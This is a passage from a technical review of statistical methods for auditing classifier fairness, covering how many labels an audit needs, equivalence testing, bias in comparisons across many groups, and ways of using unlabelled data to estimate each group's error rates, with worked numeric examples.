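| 2,000 | 80 | ±7.0 | 7% | 29% |
| 8,000 | 320 | ±3.5 | under 1% | 80% |
| 20,000 | 800 | ±2.2 | under 1% | 99% |

In a quarter of samples with 400 labels, the classifier appears to have a lower error rate for the minority than for the majority. In another 7 percent, the two rates appear equal.

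The formula becomes unreliable with so few positives. The classifier has a 19 percent chance of finding all 16 minority positives in the sample. The estimated rate is then 100 percent, and the formula gives that group a variance of zero. But a classifier that misses 17 percent of positives would still find all 16 about one time in twenty.

Ji and colleagues avoid this problem with a Bayesian estimate, which in effect adds one found and one missed positive to the data. The estimate becomes 17/18, or 94 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 80 to almost 100 percent. In their tests with 10 to 100 labels, such intervals for the gap between groups contained the true gap 93 to 100 percent of the time.

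### Why one point of precision takes 96,000 labels

To be 95 percent sure of landing within 1 point of the true gap, an auditor needs a standard error of 0.01/1.96, or 0.0051. Of N random labels, 0.16N belong to majority positives and 0.04N to minority positives, so

SE² = (0.0475/0.16 + 0.09/0.04) / N = 2.55 / N

Solving for N gives about 98,000 labels, almost five times the number of people in the example. Ji and colleagues similarly found that at least 96,000 labels were necessary in simulations with 10,000 samples of each size. (If the minority had the higher true positive rate, the formula would give about 67,000.) Only 4 percent of these labels belong to minority positives, so most of the labels add little precision.

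Errors on real data are also large. With 200 labels, the estimated gap between the sexes in a small neural network's true positive rate was wrong by an average of 16 percentage points in Adult and 10 in COMPAS. For race in Adult, some samples had no positives in one group, so there was no estimate. The average error for sex in German Credit was a misleadingly low 0.7 points, because the 200 labels covered most of the 334-person test set that defined the "true" gap.

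Published audits sometimes rely on very small counts. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) compares true positive rates between racial groups with 43 and 31 hospital readmissions. If both rates were near 50 percent, the 95 percent interval for the difference between them would be about ±23 points. The readmissions came from only 38 and 24 patients, so they contain less information than if each had come from a different patient.

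### Why "no significant gap" is not evidence of fairness

An audit with few labels can miss a real gap between groups, so finding no significant gap is weak evidence that the classifier is fair. In the running example, an audit with 400 labels would find no significant gap about 90 percent of the time, even though the true gap is 5 points. With a million labels, even a gap of half a point would usually be significant.

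Tang, Xie and colleagues (2026) make this mistake in *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing*, where their algorithm certifies a model as fair whenever its test finds no significant gap. *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026) describes a more careful audit, of software that helps decide in advance whether an insurer will cover a treatment. The audit uses significance tests only for screening and bases its main assessment on a tolerance set beforehand.

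Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, recommend equivalence testing, which drug regulators already use to check that two medicines work alike. The auditor starts from the assumption that the gap is at least as large as the tolerance, and passes the model only if the data contradict this. In practice, the auditor computes a 90 percent interval, which corresponds to a 5 percent test at each end of the tolerance band. There are three possible verdicts:

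- The model passes if the whole interval lies inside the band.
- It fails if the whole interval lies outside.
- Otherwise the audit has insufficient information.

Suppose the tolerance is 10 points and the auditor observes a gap of 5. The interval runs from −8 to 18 points with 400 labels and from −1 to 11 with 2,000. Both intervals extend beyond the tolerance, so the information is insufficient in either case. With 8,000 labels, the interval runs from 2 to 8, so the model passes even though the gap is statistically significant. An audit with 400 labels could hardly ever end in a pass, because even an observed gap of zero would give an interval of ±13 points.

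Huang and Hooker also give a formula for planning the sample. For a true gap of 5 points and a tolerance of 10, an 80 percent chance of passing requires

N = 2.55 × (1.645 + 0.84)² / (0.10 − 0.05)² ≈ 6,300

labels. The factor 1.645 comes from the 5 percent test and 0.84 from the 80 percent chance. Halving the distance between the true gap and the tolerance would quadruple the number.

The burden of proof can also lie on the auditor. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) presumes that the gap is acceptable and declares a violation only if the gap's lower confidence limit exceeds the tolerance. This suits a regulator about to impose a penalty. For early warnings, the paper proposes more sensitive tests that raise more false alarms.

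When labels are few, whether a classifier passes an audit can depend on what the auditor presumes. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024) compares an "optimist", who presumes that a model performs well enough for every group, with a "pessimist", who presumes that it does not. Suppose the standard is a true positive rate of 85 percent and the audit has 16 minority positives. Under the paper's formulas, the optimist accepts the classifier even if it misses five of the 16, while the pessimist rejects it if it misses one. The optimist's rule also gives developers a reason to label fewer minority cases, since fewer labels widen the interval and make failure less likely.

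Pass-or-fail verdicts near the 5-point threshold can also change when the same models run with different numerical settings, such as lower precision. In *Same Model, Different People*, this changed 6 of the 17 verdicts whose interval contained the threshold and none of the 43 whose interval excluded it.

More labels would not settle every question about a gap between groups. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that even the best possible model usually performs differently across groups whose data differ. Suppose half of one group has a 20 percent risk of disease and half has an 80 percent risk, while another group is split evenly between risks of 40 and 60 percent. A model that predicts every risk correctly and uses a threshold of 50 percent will find 80 percent of the people with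 the disease in the first group and 60 percent in the second. The gap arises because people with and without the disease are harder to tell apart in the second group using the features the model has.

### Many groups at once

Auditors often compare more than two groups and report the largest gap. This number is too high on average, because the largest gap tends to be between a group whose rate was overestimated by chance and one whose rate was underestimated. Suppose an audit has 800 labelled positives, split equally among the groups, and the true positive rate is exactly 90 percent in every group. The observed gap between the best and worst groups averages about 2 points with two groups, about 10 with ten groups and about 26 with 40 groups.

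In *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) found the same upward bias in all six summaries of group differences they examined. When they simulated 5,000 people divided into 5 to 150 equal groups, the bias grew with the number of groups. An auditor could therefore conclude that a model treats people less equally by language than by age merely because there are more languages than age bands.

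They suggest reporting the variance of the group rates instead, because its bias is easy to remove. The observed variance equals, on average, the true variance plus the average squared standard error, so subtracting the second term corrects it. For example, suppose ten groups have 80 labelled positives each and the observed variance of their true positive rates is 0.0020. Sampling error accounts for about 0.0011 of this. Subtracting it leaves 0.0009, which lowers the estimated standard deviation between groups from 4.5 to 3 percentage points.

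Confidence intervals for such summaries need a second correction. Auditors often compute them with the bootstrap, repeatedly drawing new samples from the labelled data, with replacement, and recalculating the summary for each one. This resampling adds more chance variation, so the auditor has to subtract roughly twice as much.

In simulations with 100 groups, nominal 95 percent intervals contained the true variance 0 to 15 percent of the time without any correction, 0 to 68 percent with one correction, and 93 to almost 100 percent with both. On the Adult dataset, the uncorrected intervals indicated differences in true positive rate by race and by age, but the corrected intervals included zero, so it is unclear whether the differences exist. The smallest age group made up 0.1 percent of the test set, or about 15 people.

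An auditor may also want to know which groups a model serves badly. If 20 independent groups each get a 95 percent interval, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one is wrong. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, use the bootstrap to compute intervals that have a chosen probability of all being correct at once. In each bootstrap sample, they record the largest deviation over all groups, after scaling for group size, and make the intervals wide enough to cover 95 percent of these largest deviations. This works for overlapping groups, such as women and women under 25.

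To flag problems, they use a less strict guarantee that limits the expected share of false flags. In COMPAS data on 6,781 people, they examined 58 groups defined by race, gender and age. They flagged groups whose false positive rate was at least 5 percentage points above average, limiting the expected share of false flags to 10 percent.

The empirical-likelihood method of Tang and colleagues reweights the labelled examples instead of resampling them. For each candidate value of the gap, it finds the weights closest to equal that make the weighted gap match that value. If those weights are very unequal, the candidate is implausible.

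In simulations with 2 to 10 groups and at least 200 examples per group, the method's 95 percent intervals contained the true values 94 to 95 percent of the time, compared with 89 to 93 percent for the bootstrap. With ten groups and 4,000 examples, the computations took 28 minutes instead of 50, and a simplified version took about 2 seconds. But if a group has 16 positives and the classifier finds them all, every weighting of the examples gives a rate of 100 percent, so the interval shrinks to a single point.

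No statistical method can make up for having almost no data on a group. Himmelreich and colleagues calculate that just six attributes, including 9 ethnic backgrounds and 12 nationalities or localities, define 2,592 groups, which is more than the 2,000 labels in the running example.

*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) describes a "no-power" zone, in which a group is too small for any difference in its share of negative decisions to be statistically significant. For example, if a classifier rejects 60 percent of all applicants, it has an 8 percent chance of rejecting all five members of a group by luck. An audit of this classifier at the 5 percent significance level therefore cannot detect discrimination against a group of five, even if all five are rejected.

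One response is to relax the standard for small groups. Kearns and colleagues did this by multiplying each group's gap by its share of the population. Himmelreich and colleagues object that this protects small groups least. If a model is 85 percent accurate overall but 15 percent accurate for a group that makes up 1 percent of the data, weighting reduces the 70-point gap to 0.7 points.

Another response is pooling, which uses data on the other groups to improve the estimate for a small one. The basic idea is to move each group's estimate towards the average, and further when the group has few labels. Gao and Gronsbell cite model-based estimators of this kind by Miller and colleagues (2021).

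Suppose the average true positive rate is 93 percent and groups typically differ from it by 3 points. In one group, the classifier finds 12 of 16 positives, or 75 percent. The standard error is about 7.5 points, so most of the shortfall could be chance, and pooling the group's result with the average gives an estimate of about 90 percent. Pooling reduces the average error, but it can hide a group for which the classifier really does perform badly. Ji and colleagues pooled information when they recalibrated scores for each group, which made little difference in most of their tests but prevented a few very large errors.

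### Choosing whom to label

Auditors who know everyone's group before labelling can choose how many people to label from each group. If half of the 400 labels go to the minority, the sample includes about 40 positives from each group, instead of 64 from the majority and 16 from the minority. The 95 percent interval narrows from ±15.6 to ±11.5 points. A random sample would need about 740 labels to be as precise.

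The split does not have to be exactly equal. The interval is narrowest when the minority gets 58 percent of the labels, but it is then less than 0.2 points narrower than with an equal split. Because the sample no longer represents the whole population, the auditor has to weight the groups by their true shares when estimating overall accuracy.

The classifier's decisions can also guide the choice of whom to label. All the missed positives are among the people it marked negative, and the number of missed positives is the main unknown in the true positive rate. In the running example, the auditor should use about nine in ten of each group's labels on people marked negative. The auditor then multiplies the share of positives in each labelled sample by the number of people that sample represents. This narrows the interval to about ±10 points.

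Importance sampling extends the idea to individuals. The auditor might select each borderline case for labelling with 50 percent probability and every other case with 10 percent probability, then count each labelled borderline case twice and each other labelled case ten times. Without these weights, the estimate would be biased.

### Stopping early and active auditing

Some audits need fewer labels than planned because the answer becomes clear early. But an auditor who tests for significance after every batch of labels and stops at the first significant result will raise too many false alarms. With five equally spaced tests at the 5 percent level, the chance of a false alarm rises to about 14 percent.

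Sequential tests allow early stopping without this problem. The best-known one, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, compares two specific possibilities. Suppose the auditor already knows that the classifier misses 5 percent of majority positives and wants to know whether it misses 5 or 10 percent in the minority:

1. Start with a ratio of 1.
2. Label minority patients in random order and ignore those who turn out to be negative.
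3. If the classifier missed a positive, double the ratio, because a miss is twice as likely at a 10 percent miss rate.
4. If it found the positive, multiply the ratio by 0.90/0.95, or about 0.95.
5. Stop and conclude that the miss rate is 10 percent if the ratio reaches 16, or 5 percent if it falls to 0.21.

These limits keep the chance of a false alarm near 5 percent and the chance of overlooking the higher miss rate near 20 percent. A test of fixed size with the same error rates needs about 150 minority positives. Wald's formulas give an average of roughly 100 for the sequential test if the miss rate is 10 percent and 80 if it is 5 percent, which is a third to a half fewer. A single audit can still need more positives than the fixed test. Audits that stop early also tend to overestimate the gap, because they stop when the evidence happens to look strong.

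Active auditing uses the answers to previous cases to choose the next one. In *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026), an outside auditor submits cases to a company's model and compares the share of each group that the model marks positive. Ajarra and Basu prove that the number of cases needed grows at most in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the permitted error. Ordinary random sampling needs a number proportional to 1/ε².

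The guarantee assumes that the model belongs to a known family of classifiers of limited complexity, and the limit rises with that complexity. One version still works if a company falsifies its answers less than half the time. The method reduces the number of queries to the model but not the number of trusted labels, so an audit of true positive rates would still need somebody to diagnose the patients.

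### Dividing the label budget

Every label used for training or tuning is unavailable for the audit. The next table shows this trade-off for a total of 2,000 labels in the running example.

| Audit labels | Left for training and tuning | 95% interval, random sample | 95% interval, half from the minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1,600 | ±15.6 | ±11.5 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | ±9.9 | ±7.3 |
| 1,500 | 500 | ±8.1 | ±5.9 |
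| 2,000 | 0 | ±7.0 | ±5.1 |

An audit of 1,000 labels, half of them from the minority, is almost as precise as a random audit that uses the whole budget. It leaves the developers 1,000 labels for training and tuning, 600 fewer than a conventional split would. They can estimate how much those 600 labels would improve the model by training on 500 and then on 1,000 labels and comparing the results on the tuning set. If accuracy barely changes, the 600 labels are more useful in the audit.

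It makes sense for developers to work out how many labels the audit needs first. Once they have chosen a tolerance, they can use the formula to check whether their budget could give a verdict. Suppose half the audit labels come from the minority and the classifier finds 90 percent of positives in both groups. With a tolerance of 10 points, about 1,500 audit labels would give the classifier an 80 percent chance of passing. With a tolerance of 5 points, the same chance would require about 6,200 labels. Developers with only 2,000 labels would know in advance that an audit with the 5-point tolerance was likely to end with insufficient information.

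Cross-validation lets developers use the same labels for both training and auditing. They divide the labels into five parts, train on four, test on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been the test set. Every label then contributes to the estimated gap in error rates between groups. But the estimate is an average over five models, each trained on 80 percent of the labels, rather than a measurement of the final model. The developers also have to repeat all tuning within each round, or the test labels will influence the model.

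Audit labels stop being an independent check on a model once developers use them to repair it. Suppose a classifier fails its audit, and the developers build ten new versions that all still have a true gap of 5 points. They then choose the version with the smallest observed gap. With 2,000 audit labels and independent chance errors, that gap would average about −0.5 points, so the chosen version would appear to have no gap. The effect is smaller when all ten versions are tested on the same people, because their errors are then less independent. The developers would still need new labels to check the version they chose.

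## Using unlabelled data to estimate group error rates

The audits in the previous section used only people with trusted labels, which in the running example leaves out 18,000 of the 20,000 people. The classifier has scored everyone, so the auditor knows how many people in each group it marked positive and its confidence in each prediction. Using this information can make an estimated gap much more precise, but it can also produce a narrow margin of error around a wrong value.

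### Why a model cannot grade itself

The easiest way to use the unlabelled data is to treat the classifier's decisions as the true labels, but this makes the audit circular, because it compares the decisions with themselves. Everyone the classifier marked positive counts as a real positive and everyone else as a real negative, so the true positive rate is 100 percent and the false positive rate is zero in both groups, however bad the classifier is.

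The problem is harder to notice when the auditor mixes pseudo-labels with trusted labels. Suppose the auditor adds the classifier's decisions about the 18,000 unlabelled people to the 2,000 trusted labels. In the minority, the trusted labels include 80 positives, of whom the classifier found 72. The pseudo-labels add 936 people counted as positive, all of whom the classifier found by definition. The estimated true positive rate is therefore 1,008/1,016, or 99.2 percent. The same calculation gives 99.6 percent for the majority. The estimated gap shrinks from 5 points to 0.4, with a 95 percent interval of about ±0.6 points. This interval is far narrower than the ±7.0 points from the trusted labels alone, but it does not contain the true gap.

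A less crude method treats the scores as probabilities. For each group, the auditor divides the total score of the members marked positive by the total score of all members. If the scores are calibrated within the group, this gives the correct true positive rate. But suppose an overconfident classifier gives an average score of 0.95 to the 1,040 minority members it marked positive and 0.01 to the other 2,960. The estimate is then 988/1,018, or 97 percent, although the actual rate is 90 percent. Overconfidence is common in models trained on few labels, so the scores need correcting.

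The methods below use trusted labels for that correction. They all assume that labels are missing completely at random, meaning that whether a person has a label does not depend on their features, group or true class.

### Bayesian calibration

Ji and colleagues recalibrate the scores before using them. To estimate a gap in accuracy, the auditor takes four steps:

1. Fit a beta calibration curve to the labelled examples of each group. The Bayesian version draws 800 plausible curves per group instead of choosing a single best one.
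2. Use one of these curves to turn each unlabelled person's score into a probability of being positive. For people marked positive, this is also the probability that the decision is right. For the others, that probability is 1 minus the result.
3. Add up these probabilities, add the number of right decisions among the labelled people, and divide by the size of the group.
4. Subtract one group's accuracy from the other's, then repeat for all 800 draws. The average is the estimate, and the spread gives a 95 percent interval.

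Suppose the classifier is right about 360 of 400 labelled minority members, and its probabilities of being right about the other 3,600 add up to 3,204. The group's estimated accuracy is 3,564/4,000, or 89.1 percent. To estimate the true positive rate, the auditor adds up the probabilities of being positive for the people the classifier marks positive, then divides that sum by the corresponding sum for the whole group.

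Ji and colleagues tested the method on six datasets with four kinds of classifier. The table shows the average error, in percentage points, of the estimated gap in true positive rate with 200 labels. "Labels only" is their Bayesian estimate from the previous section. Naive Bayes is a classifier that treats all features as independent within each class. The Bank dataset contains a Portuguese bank's marketing records.

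| Dataset and groups | Neural network, labels only | Neural network, Bayesian calibration | Naive Bayes, labels only | Naive Bayes, Bayesian calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, race | 12.5 | 5.8 | 14.6 | 3.0 |
| Adult, sex | 14.3 | 4.3 | 13.4 | 11.5 |
| Bank, age | 15.0 | 4.8 | 15.7 | 2.3 |
| German Credit, age | 4.7 | 3.0 | 6.5 | 2.8 |
| German Credit, sex | 1.0 | 1.6 | 4.7 | 2.2 |
| COMPAS, race | 7.6 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 2.0 |
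| COMPAS, sex | 9.5 | 1.9 | 5.5 | 0.3 |
| COMPAS (violent crime), sex | 12.2 | 2.9 | 10.0 | 1.3 |

Bayesian calibration was more accurate in 15 of the 16 comparisons. The exception is German Credit, with its small test set.

The method helped even with 10 labels. It cut the average error in the neural network's estimated accuracy gap from 14–22 points to 2.5–8 points on every dataset except Ricci, which has only 40 test cases. Ten labels provide little information about two calibration curves, so these estimates rely mainly on the classifier's own scores and on the method's starting assumption that the scores need only moderate correction. The estimates were poor when the scores were poor. For naive Bayes on COMPAS, the estimated accuracy gap between the sexes was still wrong by 13.7 points on average.

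More labels do not always reduce the error of estimates that use unlabelled data. For naive Bayes on Adult, such an estimate of the gap in true positive rate between the sexes had an error of 11.7 points with 40 labels, 11.4 with 100 and 11.5 with 200. Over the same range, the labels-only error fell from 21.1 to 13.4 points, so it would probably have become the smaller of the two with a few hundred labels. For a random forest's accuracy gap on the same data, the labels-only error was smaller with 1,000 labels, at 1.5 points compared with 2.0.

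The reason is that a beta curve has only three parameters and cannot take every shape. Ji and colleagues prove that, for a given classifier, the expected error of the estimated gap is limited by

|Δ̂ − Δ| ≤ e₀ + e₁

where Δ is the true gap, Δ̂ is the estimate averaged over the plausible curves, and e₀ and e₁ are the average distances between each group's fitted curve and its true one. If the curves are off by 2 points in one group and 3 in the other, the estimated accuracy gap is off by at most 5 points.

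Errors in an estimated true positive rate can be larger, because the auditor divides by the share of positives. In the running example, 18 percent of the minority are positives the classifier found and 2 percent are positives it missed, so the true positive rate is 90 percent. If the fitted curve is 2 points too high on average, and the whole excess falls on people the classifier marked negative, the auditor estimates the missed share at 4 percent and the true positive rate at 18/22, or 82 percent.

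### Prediction-powered inference

Another approach uses the trusted labels to correct the final estimate instead of the scores. Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues named it prediction-powered inference in 2023, but the idea is older. *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) calls the basic formula the difference estimator, which is also the name of a method from survey research.

Suppose the auditor wants the minority's accuracy. The classifier is right about 90 percent of the 400 labelled members. A prediction of its correctness, such as its own confidence, averages 92 percent for these people but only 90 percent for the 3,600 unlabelled ones. The labelled people therefore seem to have been slightly easy cases, and the auditor lowers the estimate by the difference:

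90 + (90 − 92) = 88 percent

If the predictions are 10 points too high for everyone, both averages rise by 10 and the difference stays the same. Bad predictions therefore do not bias the estimate, but they can make it less precise.

To prevent that loss of precision, *PPI++* (2023) multiplies the correction by a weight, λ. A weight of 0 ignores the predictions, and a weight of 1 gives the basic method. The best weight follows from the variance. Let n be the number of labelled people and N the number of unlabelled people. Let V be the variance of the target (here, whether a decision is right), W the variance of its prediction and C the covariance between them. The estimate is

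(average target, labelled) + λ × (average prediction, unlabelled − average prediction, labelled)

The labelled and unlabelled people are independent samples, so their variances add up:

variance = (V − 2λC + λ²W) / n + λ²W / N

This is smallest when

λ = (C / W) × N / (n + N)

Substituting this weight into the variance gives

variance = (V / n) × (1 − r² × N / (n + N))

where r is the correlation between target and prediction, so r² = C²/(VW). V/n is the variance from labels alone, and the factor in brackets shows how much of it remains. With a tenth of the people labelled, N/(n + N) is 0.9. The table applies the formula to the running example's 2,000 labels.

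| Correlation (r) | Variance compared with labels alone | Number of labels with the same precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.92 | 2,180 |
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 2,580 |
| 0.7 | 0.56 | 3,580 |
| 0.9 | 0.27 | 7,380 |
| 1.0 | 0.10 | 20,000 |

With ten percent of the data labelled, and predictions weighted to minimise the variance of the estimate, a correlation of 0.7 between target and prediction gives the same precision as having about 1.8 times as many labels and no predictions. The basic method, which fixes the weight at 1, is riskier. If target and prediction have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, it gives an estimate with 11 percent more variance than using the labels alone.

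### Why a classifier is bad at predicting its own mistakes

In an audit, the correlation is often lower than the classifier's accuracy suggests. The auditor wants to estimate how often the classifier is right, and its decisions already use most of the information available to the classifier, which leaves little for predicting which decisions are correct. In the running example, the decisions have a correlation of 0.73 with the true classes in the minority, so the unlabelled data would nearly double the value of the labels for estimating how many minority members are ill. The gain is smaller for estimating how often the classifier is right.

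Suppose the classifier is perfectly calibrated, with a confidence of 99 percent in half of its decisions and 81 percent in the other half, so it is right 90 percent of the time. The variance of its confidence is 0.0081, and the variance of its correctness is 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.09. For a calibrated model, the squared correlation between confidence and correctness, r², is the ratio of these variances, 0.09, so r is only 0.3. Using the unlabelled people then helps about as much as having 9 percent more labels.

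*AutoEval Done Right* (Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2024) measured the benefit for five networks that classify ImageNet photographs. Using each network's confidence to predict its correctness was as useful as having about 50 percent more labels, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.58 by the formula above. The paper also estimated how well several models predicted the effects of mutations on a protein, using a separate model to supply the missing measurements. The weighted method was again as useful as having about 50 percent more labels, while the basic method did worse than using the labels alone.

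A separate model can also predict whether the classifier is right better than the classifier itself can. Suppose a language model labels people correctly 95 percent of the time, and its mistakes are independent of the classifier's. Whether the two agree then has a correlation of 0.78 with whether the classifier is right, which makes each trusted label as informative as about 2.2 labels used alone. Real gains may be smaller. When Boyeau and colleagues used language models to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred, the gain was 20 to 35 percent, depending on the language model.

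### Choosing the weight from few labels

The formula assumes that the auditor knows the best weight, but that weight depends on C, which has to be calculated from the same few labels as the estimate. *PPI++* describes the weighted estimator as "never worse than classical inference". *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that this is guaranteed only when there are many labels.

They calculated the weighted method's exact variance with n labels and unlimited unlabelled data. If the target and prediction are normally distributed, the method has a lower variance than using the labels alone only if the correlation between target and prediction is above 1/√(n − 2), which is 0.11 with 80 labels and 0.27 with 16. Below this threshold, errors in the estimated weight add more variance than the predictions remove.

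Using the same labels to choose the weight and compute the estimate also tends to make the calculated interval too narrow, because the auditor chooses the weight that makes the estimate look most precise on those labels. Mani and colleagues therefore examine cross-fitting, in which each half of the labels sets the weight for the other half. This makes the estimate unbiased, but each weight depends on half as many labels. For bell curves, the threshold rises to 0.16 with 80 labels and 0.41 with 16.

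Correctness is a yes-or-no outcome and does not follow a bell curve, so these thresholds are only a rough guide. Still, a correlation of 0.3 would probably not improve the error estimate for a group with 16 labels, and groups of about that size most need the improvement. *Regression for the Mean* (2024) also identifies the noisy weight as the main difficulty and recommends a more stable estimate of it, called Ridge-PPI.

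### Infairness

The methods so far use only the scores or predictions. Hospitals often know more about each patient, such as age or type of insurance, and these details may indicate which patients the classifier missed. Gao and Gronsbell developed a method called Infairness that can use this information. It has three steps:

1. For each group, fit a logistic regression to the labelled people that predicts the true class. Its inputs are the classifier's decision, a flexible curve of the score and, if useful, other details about the person.
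2. Use this imputation model to give every unlabelled person a probability of being positive.
3. Estimate the true positive rate by dividing the sum of these probabilities for people marked positive by the sum for the whole group.

The benefit comes from distinguishing between people who received the same decision. Suppose that 160 of the 2,960 minority members marked negative have scores just below the threshold, and 64 of them are positive. The other 2,800 have low scores, and only 16 of them are positive. With plenty of unlabelled people, imputing labels from the decision alone would reduce the variance of the minority's estimated true positive rate by 9 percent, compared with 36 percent if the imputation also distinguished these two score levels.

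This procedure resembles Bayesian calibration, but including the decision and the score as inputs protects it against bias. In a fitted logistic regression, the predicted probabilities weighted by any input add up to the same total as the real labels weighted by that input. Infairness adds a small penalty to stabilise the fit, so the totals match only approximately. The constant term makes the predicted number of positives match the real number, and including the decision makes the numbers match among the people marked positive too. The score is needed for measures that use it directly, such as the Brier score.

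In the running example, the classifier marked 104 of the 400 labelled minority members positive, and 72 of those 104 are really positive. Another 8 positives are among the 296 people it marked negative. The imputation model's probabilities add up to 72 for the first set and 8 for the second, even if its curve has the wrong shape. The unlabelled people come from the same population, so the split between found and missed positives is also right on average for them. A beta curve may not preserve this split. It might assign 68 of the 80 positives to the first set and 12 to the second, which would lower the estimated true positive rate from 90 to 85 percent.

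The protection against a wrong imputation model covers bias but not precision. Gao and Gronsbell prove that the estimates have lower variance than those from labelled data alone if the imputation model is correct. If the model is wrong but a close approximation, they still expect lower variance but cannot guarantee it.

### Two medical audits

Gao and Gronsbell used Infairness to audit the depression classifier from the first section, with its 872 labelled and 28,766 unlabelled patients. The patients came from MIMIC-III, a collection of intensive-care records from a Boston hospital, and the imputation could use their age, sex, marital status and insurance. Infairness reduced the variance of the estimated gaps in true and false positive rates between White and non-White patients by at least 43.5 percent compared with using labels alone. An audit using only labelled patients would have needed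 about 1,540 of them to be as precise.

A 43.5 percent lower variance makes the interval about 25 percent narrower, which is a limited benefit. None of the methods found a significant gap in this audit.

The second audit concerned a classifier that detects enlarged hearts in chest X-rays. It used 500 images labelled by radiologists and 64,740 unlabelled ones, with age as the only extra variable. Infairness reduced the variance of the estimated gap between the sexes by 61 percent for true positive rate and by about 49 percent for false positive rate. (The paper gives 56.3 percent for the second figure, which does not match the reported ratio of 1.97 between the two methods' variances.) The results suggested a possible gap between the sexes in true positive rate.

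Both audits also included an older method from *Semi-Supervised Approaches to Efficient Evaluation of Model Prediction Performance* (Gronsbell and Cai, 2017). It estimates the share of positives at each score by averaging the labels of people with similar scores, then applies the result to the unlabelled people, using no details about them except their scores. Infairness was clearly more precise than this method on the hospital records, where it had four extra details, but its advantage was smaller on the X-rays.

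An auditor can combine Infairness with a better choice of whom to label, because it remains valid if the auditor labels a fixed number of randomly chosen people from each group. In the running example, taking half of the 2,000 labels from the minority narrowed the interval to ±5.1 points. If Infairness then reduced the variance as much as it did in the depression audit, the interval would be about ±3.8 points.

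Very small groups remain a problem. With 400 random labels, the running example has only about 16 minority positives, of whom the classifier missed one or two. An imputation model cannot learn what missed patients look like from one or two people. In a simulation with 100 labels, about 40 of them in the smaller group, Infairness's intervals contained the true value less often than they should, as did those of the other methods, including labels alone.

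### Why more labels made Bayesian calibration worse

Gao and Gronsbell also compared the methods on simulated data, where they knew the true gap. They used a non-Bayesian version of Ji and colleagues' method that fits one beta curve per group. In the first simulation, the beta curves had the right shape, and this method was the most precise.

In the second, the scores in one group also depended on a binary variable that the curve ignored, so no beta curve could fit them. The method's 95 percent intervals contained the true gap in true positive rate only about 70 percent of the time with 400 labels, and less than 40 percent of the time with 1,000. The method substantially underestimated the gap, so an auditor would have been too confident that the classifier was fair.

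Adding labels, which normally makes an audit more reliable, here narrowed the interval around the wrong value. A bias of 1.44 times the standard error would give coverage of 70 percent. Going from 400 to 1,000 labels divides the standard error by √2.5, or 1.58, but leaves the bias unchanged, so the bias becomes 2.3 times the standard error. That gives coverage of 38 percent, in line with the simulation. By the same calculation, coverage would be below 1 percent with 4,000 labels.

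Ji and colleagues' results showed early signs of this. For race in Adult, their intervals for the neural network's accuracy gap contained the true value 99.9 percent of the time with 10 labels but 92.3 percent with 100. They acknowledged that the intervals became overconfident as labels increased and thought the shape of the curve was the likely cause.

The two studies are compatible. With few labels, chance errors are so large that a moderately biased method can still be closer to the truth on average than labels alone. Even in Gao and Gronsbell's second simulation, the biased estimate had a smaller average squared error than the labels-only estimate when there were 400 labels. Bayesian calibration can therefore be good for a rough first estimate from 10 or 50 labels. But its intervals are a poor basis for an audit's conclusion, because the auditor usually cannot tell whether the curves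 have the right shape.

Infairness kept its coverage close to 95 percent in these simulations and in four more complicated ones. It was up to 37 percent more efficient than methods that used only the score, because it also used extra details about people.

### Combining several models

An auditor may have several models for the same task, such as a hospital's old and new classifiers and a language model. *SADA* (Shan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extends prediction-powered inference to several sets of predictions. It gives each set a weight and chooses the weights together to minimise the variance of the estimate. A model that adds no useful information gets a weight near zero. If one model is perfect, it gets all the weight, even though the auditor does not know in advance which one it is.

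Adding a second model helps more when its predictions are less correlated with the first model's. Suppose each model's predictions have a correlation of 0.7 with the target. With one model, each label is worth as much as 1.8 labels used without a model. With both, it is worth 2.2 if the models' predictions have a correlation of 0.6 with each other, but only about 1.9 if that correlation is 0.9.

Shan and colleagues prove that the method is never worse than using labels alone, but again only for large samples. Every extra model adds a weight that the auditor must estimate from the same labels, so Mani and colleagues' warning probably applies more strongly here.

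Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data*, present a different method, SSME, which resembles the clustering methods described earlier. If three classifiers score every patient, each patient is a point in three-dimensional space. Ill patients mostly form one cloud and healthy patients another. SSME estimates the shape of both clouds from labelled and unlabelled patients together. It then calculates each unlabelled patient's probability of being ill, draws random labels from these probabilities, and measures the classifiers against them. It repeats the draw many times and averages the results.

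SSME models all the classifiers' scores jointly, so it does not assume, as Dawid and Skene's method does, that the classifiers make independent mistakes. In tests with 20 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled examples, its estimates of accuracy were off by 1.5 points on average, compared with 3.4 for the next best method. Estimating performance from the labels alone gave an average error 5.6 times as large as SSME's. This ratio fell to 3.0 with 50 labels and 1.6 with 100.

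Shanmugam and colleagues also estimated performance within demographic groups for classifiers that predict critical outcomes in hospital patients. The table shows the error in these estimates with 20 labels as a share of the error from using labels alone, averaged over four performance measures.

| Method | Age groups | Sexes | Racial groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on the classifiers' scores | 0.92 | 1.06 | 1.13 |
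| Dawid and Skene's method | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Bayesian calibration | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| SSME | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.39 |

SSME's estimates were clearly more accurate than Bayesian calibration's for groups defined by sex, but only slightly more accurate for groups defined by age or race. These results measure errors in estimating each group's performance, not the gaps between groups, which an audit depends on.

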